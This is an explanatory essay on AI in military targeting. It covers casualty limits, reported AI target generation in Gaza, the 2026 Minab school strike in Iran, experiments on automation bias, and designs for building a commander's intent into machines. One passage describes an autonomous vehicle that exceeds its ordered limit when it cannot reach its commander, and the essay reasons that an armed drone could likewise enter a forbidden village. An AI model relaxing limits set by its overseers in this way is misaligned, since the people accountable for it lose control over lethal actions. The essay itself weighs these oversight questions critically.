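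Supporters of numerical limits reply that judgement without numbers can be worse. Two commanders with the same facts may reach opposite conclusions, and if each records only that the harm was "not excessive", nobody can review their reasoning. If the estimate and the limit are on file, an investigator can check what the staff forecast, whether it exceeded the limit and who approved the strike. The army can also compare its forecasts with the actual deaths. Geoffrey Corn defends the limit's original purpose, which was to make commanders refer difficult cases to their superiors.

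Both positions are partly right. A cut-off does some good for strikes above it, because it brings in a second, more senior person. The danger Dorsey describes is mostly in strikes below it, which fewer people examine and which the number can seem to justify. Raising the cut-off moves more strikes below it. The record is also of limited use unless someone outside the chain of command sees it.

### Gaza

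Israel's war against Hamas in Gaza is the best-known case of a military using AI to find targets while also raising its limit on civilian deaths. Much of the public debate concerns Lavender, which press investigations describe as a system that rates individuals as suspected militants. The Israeli military disputes that description. Dorsey cites *+972 Magazine*'s 2024 investigation of Lavender, along with reporting by *The Washington Post* and by *The New York Times*, which stated in a headline that Israel had "loosened its rules" for bombing Hamas fighters.

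Air & Space Forces Magazine reports two of the claims, citing Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that campaigns to reduce civilian casualties. One is that the military had used up a list of Hamas targets compiled over years and turned to AI tools to generate new ones and keep up the pace of strikes. The other is that it reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for each high-level Hamas operative from one to 15. Spink suggested that the higher limit added to the civilian death toll. The military says that human analysts make the final decision on targets and that their decisions comply with the law of armed conflict.

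That answer covers who decides and whether the decisions are lawful, but not whether the limit rose from one to 15. The figure is second-hand, and the target's rank matters because 15 civilian deaths are much harder to justify in a strike on a junior fighter than in one on a senior commander.

The combined effect of generating more targets and accepting more deaths for each one is easy to underestimate. In an invented example, software rates 10,000 men, of whom 500 are fighters. At a strict threshold, it flags 400 men, 340 of them fighters. After working through that list, the staff lower the threshold to get more names, and the software flags 800 men in total, 440 of them fighters. The share of wrong names rises from 15 percent to 45 percent. Among the 400 added names it is 75 percent, because only 100 of those men are fighters.

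With 400 strikes and a limit of one expected civilian death per strike, officers can approve up to 400 expected civilian deaths without asking anyone more senior. Doubling the number of strikes and raising the limit to 15 increases that maximum thirtyfold, to 12,000, though a staff might describe each change as moderate. Actual deaths could be far lower. The maximum excludes the 360 men whom the software wrongly flagged, because the estimates count them as fighters.

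An analyst who has information that the software did not use could remove many of the wrong names. Confirming only that the man in the picture is the man on the list would remove none of them, because the mistake is about what he does.

Gaza is one of the most densely populated places in the world, so on the usual view a commander should accept less risk to civilians there than almost anywhere else. Yet the reported limit went up. Israel's leaders could reply that the value of the target justified the increase, because the Hamas attack of October 2023 had shown how dangerous it was to leave the group's fighters alive. Density also adds pressure to raise the limit, because a low limit rules out strikes on most fighters who live among many civilians. That pressure is therefore greatest in the places where raising the limit will kill the most people.

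It is much harder to estimate how many deaths the higher limit caused, because the number of strikes, the choice of weapons and the supply of targets also affected the toll. Isolating the limit's effect would require records of individual strikes.

### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how the Maven Smart System combined radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to attack it. Maven ran Anthropic's Claude, and according to Summers it helped generate and rank the targets. The Decoder, relaying a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that AI suggested about 1,000 targets on the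 first day.

US forces had spent years building up their precautions. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists using several intelligence sources, having teams advise on the civilian surroundings, and confirming that a target is a lawful military objective before a strike is approved. But by 2026 the Trump administration had tried to close the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection, which Congress had required, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had attacked "stupid rules of engagement" (Michigan Public, 2026). None of these accounts gives a casualty cut-off value for the campaign, so they don't show whether commanders raised one.

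### The school in Minab

On the first day, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. There is still no final count of the dead. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* says Iranian state media reported 168 people killed, most of them children. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites the same media as reporting that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

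The school stood beside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had probably once been part of it. According to a *Washington Post* analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), satellite images show that workers added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis, also points to visible signs that the building was a school and to the reported failure to compare old data with current imagery.

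Within two weeks, military investigators had preliminarily found that US Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, two people briefed on the findings told CNN. Later reporting made this look less like an oversight. Senior commanders bypassed warnings in the targeting databases that information on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, according to Cohen's sources in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The Decoder adds that an analyst had left a note identifying the site as a school, but the people preparing the strike missed it because the computer systems were not connected.

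A UN fact-finding mission gave a different account in September. It concluded that the United States had relied on insufficiently verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). The mission found no evidence of military use of the school and judged that the building was the intended target, rather than being hit by a missile meant for the compound next door. It called the strike a war crime because it found that the attackers were "aware of a substantial risk" of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The White House and the State Department dismissed the findings.

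The two accounts could both be true, since a new report about a commander could have been matched to an old record of the building. But they suggest different mistakes, because in one the staff did not know they were aiming at a school, while in the other they knew they might be and went ahead.

It is unclear whether AI contributed to the strike. Soon afterward, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people, and described the early speculation about AI as wrong. The reporting on disconnected databases came later, and critics still argue that the military relied too heavily on AI. An old database record can mislead a human planner without AI, but if Maven used the same record, it would have quickly passed on the error. AI may also have contributed indirectly, by producing so many targets that staff had little time to examine each one.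 In September, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

### Which safeguard would have saved the school?

A lower casualty cut-off would probably not have helped, if the explanation from the military's sources is right. Staff who believed the building belonged to a naval base would have counted the people inside as military personnel and estimated zero civilian deaths, which passes even the strictest limit. A higher classifier threshold would not have helped either, because the coordinates came from a database, not from software that had to recognise a school in a picture.

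The first failure was therefore in the data. A large set of old records is dangerous even if buildings seldom change use. If each building on a list has a 1 percent chance per year of passing from military to civilian use, the chance that it has done so after ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 percent. A list of 1,000 such targets would then include about 96 that are no longer military.

A check against recent images could have caught the error, and lack of time is a weak excuse for omitting it, since the school couldn't move. If comparing a record with a current image takes five minutes, 20 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a little over four hours. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to first compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. This would be a good use of AI, provided that commanders couldn't skip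 the results as easily as they reportedly skipped the earlier warnings.

Those warnings make it harder to treat Minab as purely a failure of data. The databases had flagged the problem, and according to the sources, senior officers decided that speed was worth the risk. That was a decision about risk tolerance, even though it involved no numerical threshold. A commander can set a casualty limit of zero and still accept a high risk to civilians by approving targets from old files. An explicit limit on the age of the data, such as requiring a general's approval for any target without a recent image, would have made this choice explicit.

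If the UN mission is right that the attackers knew of a substantial risk, the failure lay even more clearly in how much risk they accepted. In its other case, a strike in the city of Lamerd on the same day, the mission found that American missiles had scattered tungsten pellets over a recognisable sports complex and homes, killing 22 civilians, according to AP. Central Command denies responsibility. If the finding is correct, a collateral damage estimate should have been useful in Lamerd, because the danger came from the area the weapon covered.

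The Pentagon's own report could settle some of this. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a version in April, and Cohen writes that the command still held it in July. A US official said the report was delayed because the failures went back years and needed further examination. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In mid-October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

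By early July, the military had also not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the imagery and intelligence on a strike. Cohen's sources said this stage almost always follows a strike of this importance. The US official replied that the separate investigation had replaced it. The sources also said that Central Command shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

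## Do human checks catch the machine's mistakes?

A commander who orders more human checks reduces the risk only if the analysts reject wrong targets. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. With the same risk setting and number of checks, analysts who reject 80 of the wrong targets leave 20 open to attack, while analysts who reject only 20 leave 80. Overly suspicious analysts also do harm. If they reject 5 percent of the 900 real targets, 45 enemy weapons keep firing.

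Researchers have studied both automation bias, which is accepting a machine's bad advice, and algorithm aversion, which is rejecting its good advice. Experimental results differ on which is more common, partly because participants had very different chances to verify the advice.

### When people cannot verify the advice

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online play a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with an enemy or ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.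 The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67 percent online. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, participants deferred to a talking humanoid in 68 percent of cases and to a machine that showed its answer as plain text in 65 percent, so targeting software can be persuasive without a face.

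The participants were not soldiers, and the task did not imitate real target identification. They also could not look at the symbol again to check it. Someone with only a vague memory may reasonably defer to a partner who seems competent, and the online participants rated the robot's ability well above their own. But an officer who receives coordinates and a label without the evidence behind them is in a similar position.

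### When people can verify it

Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022 for their study *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. Then an AI or a human analyst gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer. People who knew a little about AI were more prone to automation bias than those who knew nothing or a lot.

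In May 2025 the researchers ran the same experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier trials, where participants could see enough to verify the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. Those percentages are of all the easier trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the chance of switching to its answer was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

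That still leaves out people who made the AI's mistake on their own. In practice rounds without time pressure, cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly. If they did equally well in the easier trials, they would have made the same error as the AI in about 23 of every 100 cases where it was wrong, and switched to its wrong answer in another eight. They would have caught roughly 69 of the 100 errors. Members of the public, who were 52 percent accurate in practice, would have caught only about 34. A commander should therefore worry as much about whether her analysts can identify a tank as about whether they defer to the AI.

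Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure probably overstates distrust of the AI, because it seems to count cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it. The 236 cadets each had five easier trials, with AI advice in four-ninths of them. That would produce about 524 trials with advice, and the analysis includes 516. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

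The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is better evidence, but it does not prove that West Point's training caused the lower rate. The cadets were volunteers from one course, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

Algorithm aversion can also kill people. *Trusting AI* blames automation bias for the *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner, but Kahn and colleagues cite the same case as an example of algorithm aversion. The record fits their description better, because the crew was wrong when the ship's computers were right.

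### Soldiers and officer trainees

The largest military study suggests aversion to relying on AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. Shereshevsky adds in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that giving participants more detailed information eliminated the difference, and that the study found no evidence of automation bias.

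This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's. It is weaker evidence that they catch mistakes, because the main comparison was between approval rates. Soldiers could be more cautious about the AI and still approve too many bad strikes from both sources. Extra detail that raises approval helps only when the recommendation is sound. Participants in an experiment also know that researchers are watching and that nobody is waiting for their answer.

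Some other participants seemed to ignore the machine altogether. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed film clips to officer trainees in Australia, who had to decide whether to shoot a person who might be a threat. Some clips carried labels like those an AI would add, and some of the labels were wrong. In a first round with 54 trainees, the labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the pictures were too clear for anyone to need help, so they blurred them for another 27 trainees, but the labels still had no significant effect. A test with so few people could easily have missed a moderate effect.

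The labels also failed to help trainees with decisions they often got wrong. In one set of clips, the person carried either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. When the pictures were clear and the person wore military clothing, the researchers used a model to estimate that trainees had a 94 percent chance of deciding correctly if the object was a rifle, but a 32 percent chance if it was a camera. Correct labels did not measurably change these chances. Most trainees were sure they had decided correctly even when they had shot someone holding a camera, so an analyst's confidence is a poor sign that a check has worked.

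Together, the experiments suggest that people trust their own eyes when they think they can see a target, but rely on the machine when they know they cannot. If so, a human check is weakest for the targets that most need one, such as a half-hidden vehicle or a building that nobody has photographed recently.

### What makes officers trust AI

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges, who may one day command with these systems. He used a conjoint experiment, in which officers judge descriptions of imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so the researcher can work out how much each feature affects their judgments. He writes in an article for Brookings that he varied nine features, including how forces would use the system, for what result and under what oversight.

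Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, concludes that technical performance, operational purpose and oversight all shape officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions. According to a blog post by Higher Education Whisperer (2024), US personnel he surveyed were most comfortable with non-lethal AI, and trusted lethal AI more if it protected their own troops. If that summary is right, officers will tend to trust the software most when their troops are in danger, which is also when they have most reason to accept more risk.

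Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers may approve systems they distrust, and calls this "a serious problem". Approval is therefore weak evidence that an officer thinks a system works. By contrast, soldiers in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* reported low to moderate trust and did many tasks by hand despite substantial training, perhaps because the technology was new and unfinished.

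The Pentagon wants calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how well a system performs. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Pentagon set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023, and how an Army laboratory in New Jersey was given the job of developing standards for measuring such trust in AI-enabled weapons. A questionnaire alone cannot show whether trust is calibrated. If a crew accepts 95 percent of the system's correct identifications and 90 percent of its wrong ones, its trust is badly calibrated, however highly or poorly it rates the system. To calculate those percentages, testers have to know which identifications are correct.

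### Twenty seconds per target

The experiments mostly tested about a dozen decisions, but an analyst in a large war may face hundreds in a shift. At 20 seconds per target, one analyst would need just over five and a half hours to review 1,000 targets without a break. Press reports gave a similar review time per target for Gaza, though Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong.

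Twenty seconds may be enough to see that a "tank" is a bus, but not to find out who is in a house or to compare an old record with a new photograph. If a proper check takes two minutes, the same 1,000 targets need more than 33 hours of work, or five analysts on eight-hour shifts. A second check by someone else needs another five analysts. A commander who turns the knob towards caution without adding analysts has to accept a longer queue or shorter checks. Hurried staff will probably shorten the checks, and the display would still show maximum human involvement.

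The delay from human review can limit destruction even when the review catches no errors. Shereshevsky points out that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and that armies have often held back partly because they could not find and process every target. He contrasts a human-led process that produces a hundred targets a year with an AI that produces fifty a day. Removing the human bottleneck could therefore lead to much more destruction even if every target were lawful.

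### The overturn rate

A staff can look for signs of weak checking in its own records. The US Army War College authors propose a test in which analysts should overturn about 20 percent of the identifications that a calibrated classifier scores at 80 percent. A different rate is a warning sign, but it can have more than one cause.

The table gives four invented examples, each with 1,000 identifications scored at 80 percent.

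| | Wrong identifications | Wrong ones overturned | Right ones overturned | Overturn rate | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate scores, careful analysts | 200 | 180 | 20 | 20% | 20 |
| Accurate scores, poor analysts | 200 | 100 | 100 | 20% | 100 |
| Accurate scores, analysts who approve nearly everything | 200 | 40 | 10 | 5% | 160 |
| Classifier better than its scores, careful analysts | 50 | 45 | 5 | 5% | 5 |

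A rate of 5 percent could thus mean that the analysts are approving almost everything or that the software is better than its scores suggest. The commander should slow down in the first case and perhaps reduce the checks in the second. Analysts might also approve a target because the picture is too poor to show that it is wrong. A rate of 20 percent doesn't prove that the checks work either, because poor analysts can overturn the right number of targets but choose the wrong ones.

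Chance also affects the rate. With only 100 identifications, careful work could easily produce a rate from 12 to 28 percent. With 1,000, the range narrows to about 17.5 to 22.5 percent. The staff also have to recheck the calibration when the unit moves, because a score of 0.80 can mean something quite different in a city than on the open battlefield.

The overturn rate is therefore an easy way to notice a problem, but it cannot identify the fault. To find the fault, someone has to establish what a sample of the targets actually were, using better images or a later inspection. The War College paper recommends that a separate team collect such statistics and review them regularly. It also recommends tracing individual decisions back to look for faults.

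### Does a knob make commanders too trusting?

Lowrance and colleagues left open how a commander's trust changes when she can adjust the risk setting. None of the experiments above tested this, because no participant could adjust the AI.

*Trusting AI* predicts that the controller will reduce automation bias by warning staff when the software is too uncertain for the commander's risk tolerance and a person should look for corroboration. That should help with low-scoring targets. But staff may take the absence of a warning as a sign that a target is safe to strike, and the controller would give no warning about a school bus that the software scores 0.97 for "tank".

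The West Point experiment gives some reason for concern. The researchers described some of the advisers, human and AI, as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when told the adviser was extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and outside the laboratory it would often be sensible to rely more on a better-tested adviser. In the experiment, however, the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description. A setting labelled "cautious" might similarly change a commander's behaviour without improving the system's advice.

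Researchers could give one group of officers a working risk-tolerance knob, another a fixed setting, and a third a knob that does nothing, then count how many planted errors each group approves. If officers with the dummy knob approve more errors than those with the fixed setting, the feeling of control is itself a hazard. Until someone runs such a trial, having a knob is not a good reason for a commander to reduce other safeguards.

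### What might make the checks better

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs against automation bias make people critically assess the output and verify it independently. Simplistic or confusing explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An analyst should therefore see the original image, its date and the nearby civilian sites, rather than a paragraph on why the software labelled an object a tank.

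Participants in both aircraft studies and in Holbrook's recorded their own judgement before seeing the advice, but Holbrook's participants still changed their answers to match it most of the time when it disagreed with them. Having analysts record their judgement first would be a better safeguard if a rule also sent every disagreement between analyst and software to a third person, so that the analyst could not settle it by adopting the software's answer.

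If two analysts each miss 20 percent of errors and work independently, together they should miss about 4 percent. If the second sees the first's approval and defers to it, they will still miss 20 percent. The actual figure will usually be in between, because some pictures mislead everyone. Pfaff also warns that trusting output because it matches one's experience can reinforce existing biases, and a second analyst from the same unit may have the same expectations.

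The cadets' results are encouraging for training, but short courses may be risky, because people with a little knowledge did worst in the 9,000-person survey. Training should include many cases in which the system is wrong. The Patriot crews of 2003 had too few of these in their training.

**Planted errors.** A review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Better software may therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. Supervisors could counter this by mixing known false targets into the queue, with a lock that prevents anyone from firing at them. It is unproven that this would keep analysts more alert in targeting, but it would measure how often they catch errors. If analysts reject 40 of 50 planted targets, their true catch rate is probably between 67 and 89 percent,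 and the commander can use that range to decide how many checks a mission needs.

None of these remedies helps reviewers find a target that the software never reported. Reviewers can look for such targets by spot-checking raw images, but that leaves less time for the queue. The West Point experiment could not test for these omissions because participants who received no advice had no second chance to answer.

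## What other ways are there to build a commander's judgement into a system?

A risk knob gives the software a single number, but a commander briefing a lieutenant also explains where to go, what to leave alone, when to call back and what the mission is for. Military writers and AI researchers have proposed several ways to give a machine more of this guidance, from simple limits on where it may operate to software that imitates one person's decisions.

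### Fixed bounds

In the simplest method, the commander sets an area, a period, a list of target types and a maximum number of attacks. The machine compares its position, clock, classifier output and attack count with these limits and does not attack outside them.

Matthew Corbett's *Commander's Intent for Machines*, in a 2025 collection from the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a version for jammed drones. Before launch, staff load a ranked list of enemy systems and the areas where they expect to find them. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone visits those areas in order and scans its video for anything on the list. When it finds a listed system, it estimates the coordinates and flies back towards where it lost contact until it can send them to its operator.

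Under this plan, jamming delays the decision to attack but does not transfer it to the drone. However, the information gets older during the delay. If the flight back takes six minutes, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour can be four kilometres away by the time anyone reads the coordinates.

A limit on the number of attacks works even if the software recognises nothing correctly. In the earlier example of 40 weapons with a shared flaw, 24 of 240 strikes were wrong. If each weapon could strike only twice, there would be at most 80 strikes, about eight of them wrong, however long the flaw went unnoticed. But the enemy could use up the allowance with cheap decoys. A limit on target type is weaker protection because it relies on the classifier. If the software labelled a school bus as a tank, a limit that permits attacks on tanks would not protect the bus.

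Like any approval, these limits can become outdated, and a drone that nobody can reach will keep following them until the time limit runs out.

### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" for machines that will be out of contact, or that act too fast or too slowly for people to follow. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can write an advance care directive stating what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide.

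The directive would describe the machine, the conditions it can cope with and the missions it may carry out. It would state the legal rules, the commander's goals and risk preferences, and who is responsible for which functions. It would also cover safety procedures, recovery of a damaged machine and the records the machine must keep.

The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would slow down a fast system, such as a cyber defence, and speed up a slow one, such as an undersea surveillance vessel, so that they could judge each system's decisions at a human pace. During the mission, the machine would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and take the actions authorised for them.

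This allows much finer distinctions than a knob. A commander could accept the loss of a small drone to get close pictures of the enemy, but order it to be cautious in other situations. She would also have to decide when the machine should act on its own initiative, such as whether an autonomous ship should help a stranded boat if doing so would reveal the ship's position.

Devitt acknowledges the medical precedent is discouraging. Research has often found no link between care directives and the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and patients cannot foresee every situation. Commanders face the same problem in war. Even if only ten yes-or-no facts matter to a decision, they can combine in 1,024 ways, more than any staff will discuss. Devitt hopes directives can work for a limited set of functions, since patients may change their minds about what they agreed to and machines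 will not. But a machine will also keep following a directive that its commander would by then want to change.

The machine also has to recognise which scenario it is in. In one of Devitt's examples, software identifies an enemy truck with 95 percent confidence, but the enemy has put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels. Even the most careful directive would then lead to the wrong action.

### Orders that the machine repeats back

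In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use Devitt's term for a different model, which starts from mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and leaves the method to a subordinate. They argue that constant human control of a machine depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam, whereas a machine with clear orders can continue without that link.

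In one fictional example, an unconscious soldier needs surgery. Enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander uses an autonomous ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one that may be blocked, and a well-hidden one that is steep and slow. She compares their times, chances of detection and risks of breakdown, and chooses the partly covered route.

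Her order tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If leaving the route would add more than 5 percent to the travel time, it must notify her with a recommendation. The vehicle then gives a back-brief, in which it repeats the mission, route and main constraints so she can correct any misunderstanding.

Suppose the planned drive takes 60 minutes, so 5 percent is three minutes. The track is dustier than expected, so the vehicle slows down to stay hidden and informs the commander. This adds 2 to 3 percent, or less than two minutes. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour adds 7 percent, or just over four minutes. If this is added to the earlier delay, the soldier will arrive five to six minutes late.

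The vehicle tries to report the detour, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it while it is under way. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success because the vehicle exceeded its limit to carry out her wider intent.

The decision was sensible, but the order did not specify whether the vehicle had to wait for an answer or what it should do if it could not reach her. The back-brief did not reveal this gap, because repeating an order shows only that the machine has recorded it. A more useful back-brief would have described what the vehicle would do in a difficult case, such as "If a detour takes 7 percent longer and I cannot reach you, I will take it." The commander could then have agreed or objected.

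The same freedom would be dangerous in an armed drone. Suppose our commander orders a drone to destroy a rocket launcher but to stay out of a village. The launcher drives into the village, and the radio link fails. By the reasoning in the ambulance example, the drone could enter the village because destroying the launcher was the purpose of the mission. The Pentagon's 2023 directive instead requires a weapon that cannot keep to its limits to stop or get more input. Orders to a machine therefore need to distinguish limits it may relax from those it may never relax.

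Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, would give software more freedom to sort intelligence but require immediate human approval for choosing and attacking targets.

It is also unclear how a commander could tell whether a machine had understood her. Hepworth and colleagues concede that nobody has yet defined or measured a machine's side of "shared understanding". Conversing with the machine in ordinary language may even hide the problem. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn that a conversational system encourages operators to treat it like a human companion and to use it for tasks on which it hasn't been tested.

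### Imitating a particular person

A commander might find it easier to show her judgement than to write it down. In the Moment, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, studies this approach in battlefield medicine, where medics must decide whom to treat first. DARPA (2022) said that the usual tests of AI need an agreed right answer, which hard triage decisions often lack. The programme therefore tests whether software decides as a chosen person would.

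In early work for the programme, *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) used 62 scenarios to model six attributes of a decision-maker: how far they stick to protocol, treat people equally, avoid risk, stay with current patients, reward good conduct and try to save the most people. The researchers labelled the possible answers as high or low on an attribute, then told a language model which level to aim for. The model's score was the share of scenarios in which it chose an answer with that label.

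Without instructions, the best model matched the "high" target 49 percent of the time and the "low" target 51 percent. Instructions raised these rates to 80 and 76 percent. The researchers then asked each question ten times, five with the "high" instruction and five with the "low" one, and counted each answer given under the instruction opposite to the target as a vote against that answer. This raised the rates to 83 and 86 percent. Risk aversion was among the harder attributes to match, and only eight scenarios tested it.

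They also define risk aversion as a preference for outcomes that vary less, even if the average outcome is somewhat worse. This differs from what a commander usually means by accepting less risk. Suppose one strike will certainly kill two civilians, while another has a 10 percent chance of killing 15 and otherwise kills nobody. The second kills 1.5 people on average, but a "risk-averse" system might choose the first. A commander who asked for high risk aversion to reduce civilian deaths could therefore increase them.

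Later experiments used four attributes. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues measured how much people favoured patients who were not to blame for the situation, patients from their own unit, their own safety, and searching for more casualties over staying with current ones. Then 64 military medical staff saw decisions by AI systems whose attributes matched their own to different degrees. When participants had to choose between a matched system and a baseline, they chose the matched one 85 percent of the time.

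The link between match and trust was weaker, with a correlation of 0.22 when the researchers matched one attribute and 0.23 when they matched several. Match therefore accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust ratings. British and American scientists ran related trials in October 2025 and told participants only afterwards that the "medic" was AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes the method but gives no results.

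These experiments show that software can imitate some human priorities and that people tend to prefer software that shares theirs, but this does not make the decisions good. A medic who favours his own unit may prefer an AI that does the same, and a reckless commander might willingly delegate to an equally reckless system. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that shared values have to be weighed against the accuracy of the system's beliefs and the range of actions it can take. For example, an AI that fully shared our commander's concern for children would still attack a school bus if it mistook the bus for a tank.

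The programme is nevertheless moving towards greater delegation. According to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, the phase that began in April 2025 aims to let people hand over high-stakes decisions entirely, and extends the work to cybersecurity.

### Telling a language model how to weigh errors

A commander could also describe her attitude to risk in a prompt. *DecisionFlow* (2025) does this with "high" and "low" risk aversion in military triage. In *ALIGN* (2025), a model told to reward good conduct treated a thief only after treating a person who had tried to stop the theft. Such prompts change decisions, but "high" does not specify how much worse one error is than another.

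In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested a more exact instruction. They gave models 1,248 versions of medical cases and asked, in separate queries, how likely the patient was to need emergency care and whether to send the patient to hospital. Some prompts stated how much worse missing an emergency was than sending someone to hospital unnecessarily, with ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. The researchers could calculate the ratio each model was actually using by comparing its decisions with its probability estimates.

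GPT and DeepSeek models generally followed the ratio stated in the prompt closely when they could reason before answering. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to it. Anthropic's Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. When the prompt gave no ratio, the models applied their own ratios, which differed between models and changed with the amount of reasoning.

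The arithmetic is the same as for a strike threshold. Suppose our commander says that hitting a wrong object is 100 times as bad as sparing a real target. The system should then strike only above a probability of 100/101, or about 0.99. If it responds too weakly to her instruction and acts as though the ratio were 10, it will strike above 0.91. Its least certain strikes would then be wrong about one time in 11 instead of one in 101, and she could not detect the difference by rereading her order.

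Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, although they ranked patients well by urgency. Yamin and colleagues therefore suggest instead that experts review a sample of local cases and engineers find the threshold on the model's probabilities that best achieves the desired trade-off. For targeting, this would be safer than relying on a prompt, because staff could inspect the threshold and the model could not reinterpret it. They would have to repeat the work whenever the model or the surroundings changed.

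### Learning when to ask for a check

The designers of the risk knob suggested that a later controller might learn its rules instead of using written ones. One way would be reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually favours those with higher rewards. For each target, the controller would choose whether to request a human check. It would receive a reward if the analyst corrected the software and a small penalty for wasting time if the analyst changed nothing.

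Suppose the controller loses one point for every check, gains ten for every correction, and gets nothing for skipping a check. Checks then raise its score on average only if analysts correct more than 10 percent of the targets they see.

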